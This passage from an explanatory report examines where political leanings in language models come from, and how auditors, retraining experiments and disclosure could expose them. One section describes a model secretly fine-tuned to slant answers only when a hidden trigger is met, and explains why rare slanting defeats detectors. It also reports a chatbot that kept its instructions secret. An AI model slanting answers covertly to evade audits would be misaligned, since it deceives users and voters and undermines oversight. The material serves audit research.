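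Other studies disagree about which stage matters most. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites earlier work in which base models were fairly neutral politically and tuned models leaned further left. In Tam's comparison of Llama, however, fine-tuning made the model's text less partisan, and OLMo 3 had most of its policy positions before fine-tuning began. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) may help explain these differences, as it finds that some biases stay near their pretrained level throughout while others grow at every later stage. Which stage matters most probably depends on the subject and on what each developer was training for.

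A developer may still be responsible for a leaning that was already in the base model, because it also chose the pretraining text. If fine-tuning added the leaning, that doesn't show the developer had a political aim. Bladon and Bent point out that training a model to be helpful, or to refuse less, could change its attitude to countries as a side effect.

### Exchanging the ingredients

Controlled retraining can separate causes that the other designs cannot. Suppose researchers fine-tune two base models, X and Y, on each of two datasets, producing four models. With the first dataset, X gives left-leaning answers 70 per cent of the time and Y does so 50 per cent of the time. With the second, the figures are 65 and 45 per cent. Changing the dataset shifts the result by 5 points, while changing the base model shifts it by 20, so pretraining matters more than fine-tuning, at least for these models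 and datasets.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used this design, swapping fine-tuning data between models built on OLMo and models built on T5, an older Google model. It measured cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists study in people. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

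The study didn't measure political leanings, and a developer who set out to change a model's politics could choose data with a stronger effect, as Rozado did with RightWingGPT. But the same design would work for politics. Researchers could also have conservatives and liberals rate the same answers under the same guidelines, then train a model on each group's ratings. If the two models differed by as much as rival companies' models do, differences in raters would be enough to explain the gap between companies, even if the companies had no political aim.

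Outsiders can run this experiment only on small or openly released models. A large developer could run it on its own model, but would have to pay for repeated training and might not like the result.

### Influence that nobody discloses

A developer that wanted to influence elections secretly would avoid a leaning that appears in every answer, because any of the tests described earlier would find it. The model could instead answer fairly almost all the time and slant its answers only on certain occasions. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) examined how well other language models and simpler classifiers detect covert influence, which it calls "hidden intentions" without implying that a model is conscious. Methods that looked strong in controlled tests became unreliable when slanted answers were rare, because false alarms outnumbered real cases.

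Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are slanted, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the fair ones. It flags 90 slanted answers and 495 fair ones, so only about 15 per cent of its warnings are correct. For 90 per cent of its warnings to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,000 fair answers.

Kröger and Barkett's test compares whole batches of answers, so an auditor can use it to detect a change without deciding which answers are slanted. But if only one answer in 100 changes, the average barely moves. If an auditor correctly suspects a particular trigger, such as questions about one state's election, asking only about that will help more than running a larger test, because slanted answers will be common in the sample.

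Researchers can practise such searches on a model deliberately trained to have a hidden objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an exercise in which teams searched for one. The organisers of such an exercise know the objective, so they can tell whether a confident finding is correct, and can see which methods and what kind of access the searchers needed.

Organisers could test political audits in the same way. They might fine-tune five of ten models to favour one party when a secret condition is met, leave the other five alone, and ask auditors to identify the altered ones. The untouched models matter because auditors who know something is hidden will keep looking until they find it, whereas an auditor of a commercial chatbot has to be able to conclude that nothing is there. Success would still show only that auditors can find the kinds of objective that organisers think of planting.

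### What disclosure would reveal

Buyl and colleagues would rather have governments require transparency about design choices than enforce neutrality, which they consider ill-defined.

A published system prompt comes closest to showing what a developer wants, because someone wrote its instructions. Outsiders can also run the model with and without a given sentence to test its effect. But the prompt reveals nothing about training, and the published version may not cover every product. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison relays a user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, which cost 300 dollars a month, refused to show its instructions, although ordinary Grok 4 would. When the user asked whether it had orders to keep them secret, it answered yes. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the refusal left users of xAI's most expensive product unable to check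 those instructions.

Records of the training data can reveal an imbalance that nobody announced. OLMo 3's developers published such records, and *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* used them to examine the example answers from the first stage of fine-tuning. Only 2.6 per cent of the examples had a political leaning, about half the share in the pretraining datasets, but left-leaning examples were more than six times as common as right-leaning ones. In OLMo 3's main pretraining data, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content was under two to one. Testing the finished model could not have revealed this difference in the data. The records don't show why the imbalance arose or how much it changed the model's answers, and a record of only the data a developer kept doesn't show what was removed.

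Outsiders with access to a base model can see whether fine-tuning changed a leaning. To find out which part of the fine-tuning caused the change, they would also need copies of the model saved between the stages. Bladon and Bent recommend this as the next step, but few developers release such copies. Outsiders also have to trust that a model labelled "base" really is one, which was the difficulty with GLM.

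An independent auditor with full access could learn more than any of these disclosures reveal. The auditor could compare the raters' guidelines with the ratings, remove one instruction at a time, and have the company retrain a smaller model with different data. The auditor could also look for unpublished evidence of intention, such as an executive's request to change an answer or a test result that staff saw and chose to ignore. This would depend on the company handing over everything relevant and on the auditor not relying on the company's goodwill for future contracts.

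An audit also describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. Grok's web scores for the fringe claim jumped in November 2025, and an auditor who had finished before then, or had tested only the programmers' version, would have missed the change. Scarso and colleagues therefore want auditors to test continuously and through every interface that people use.
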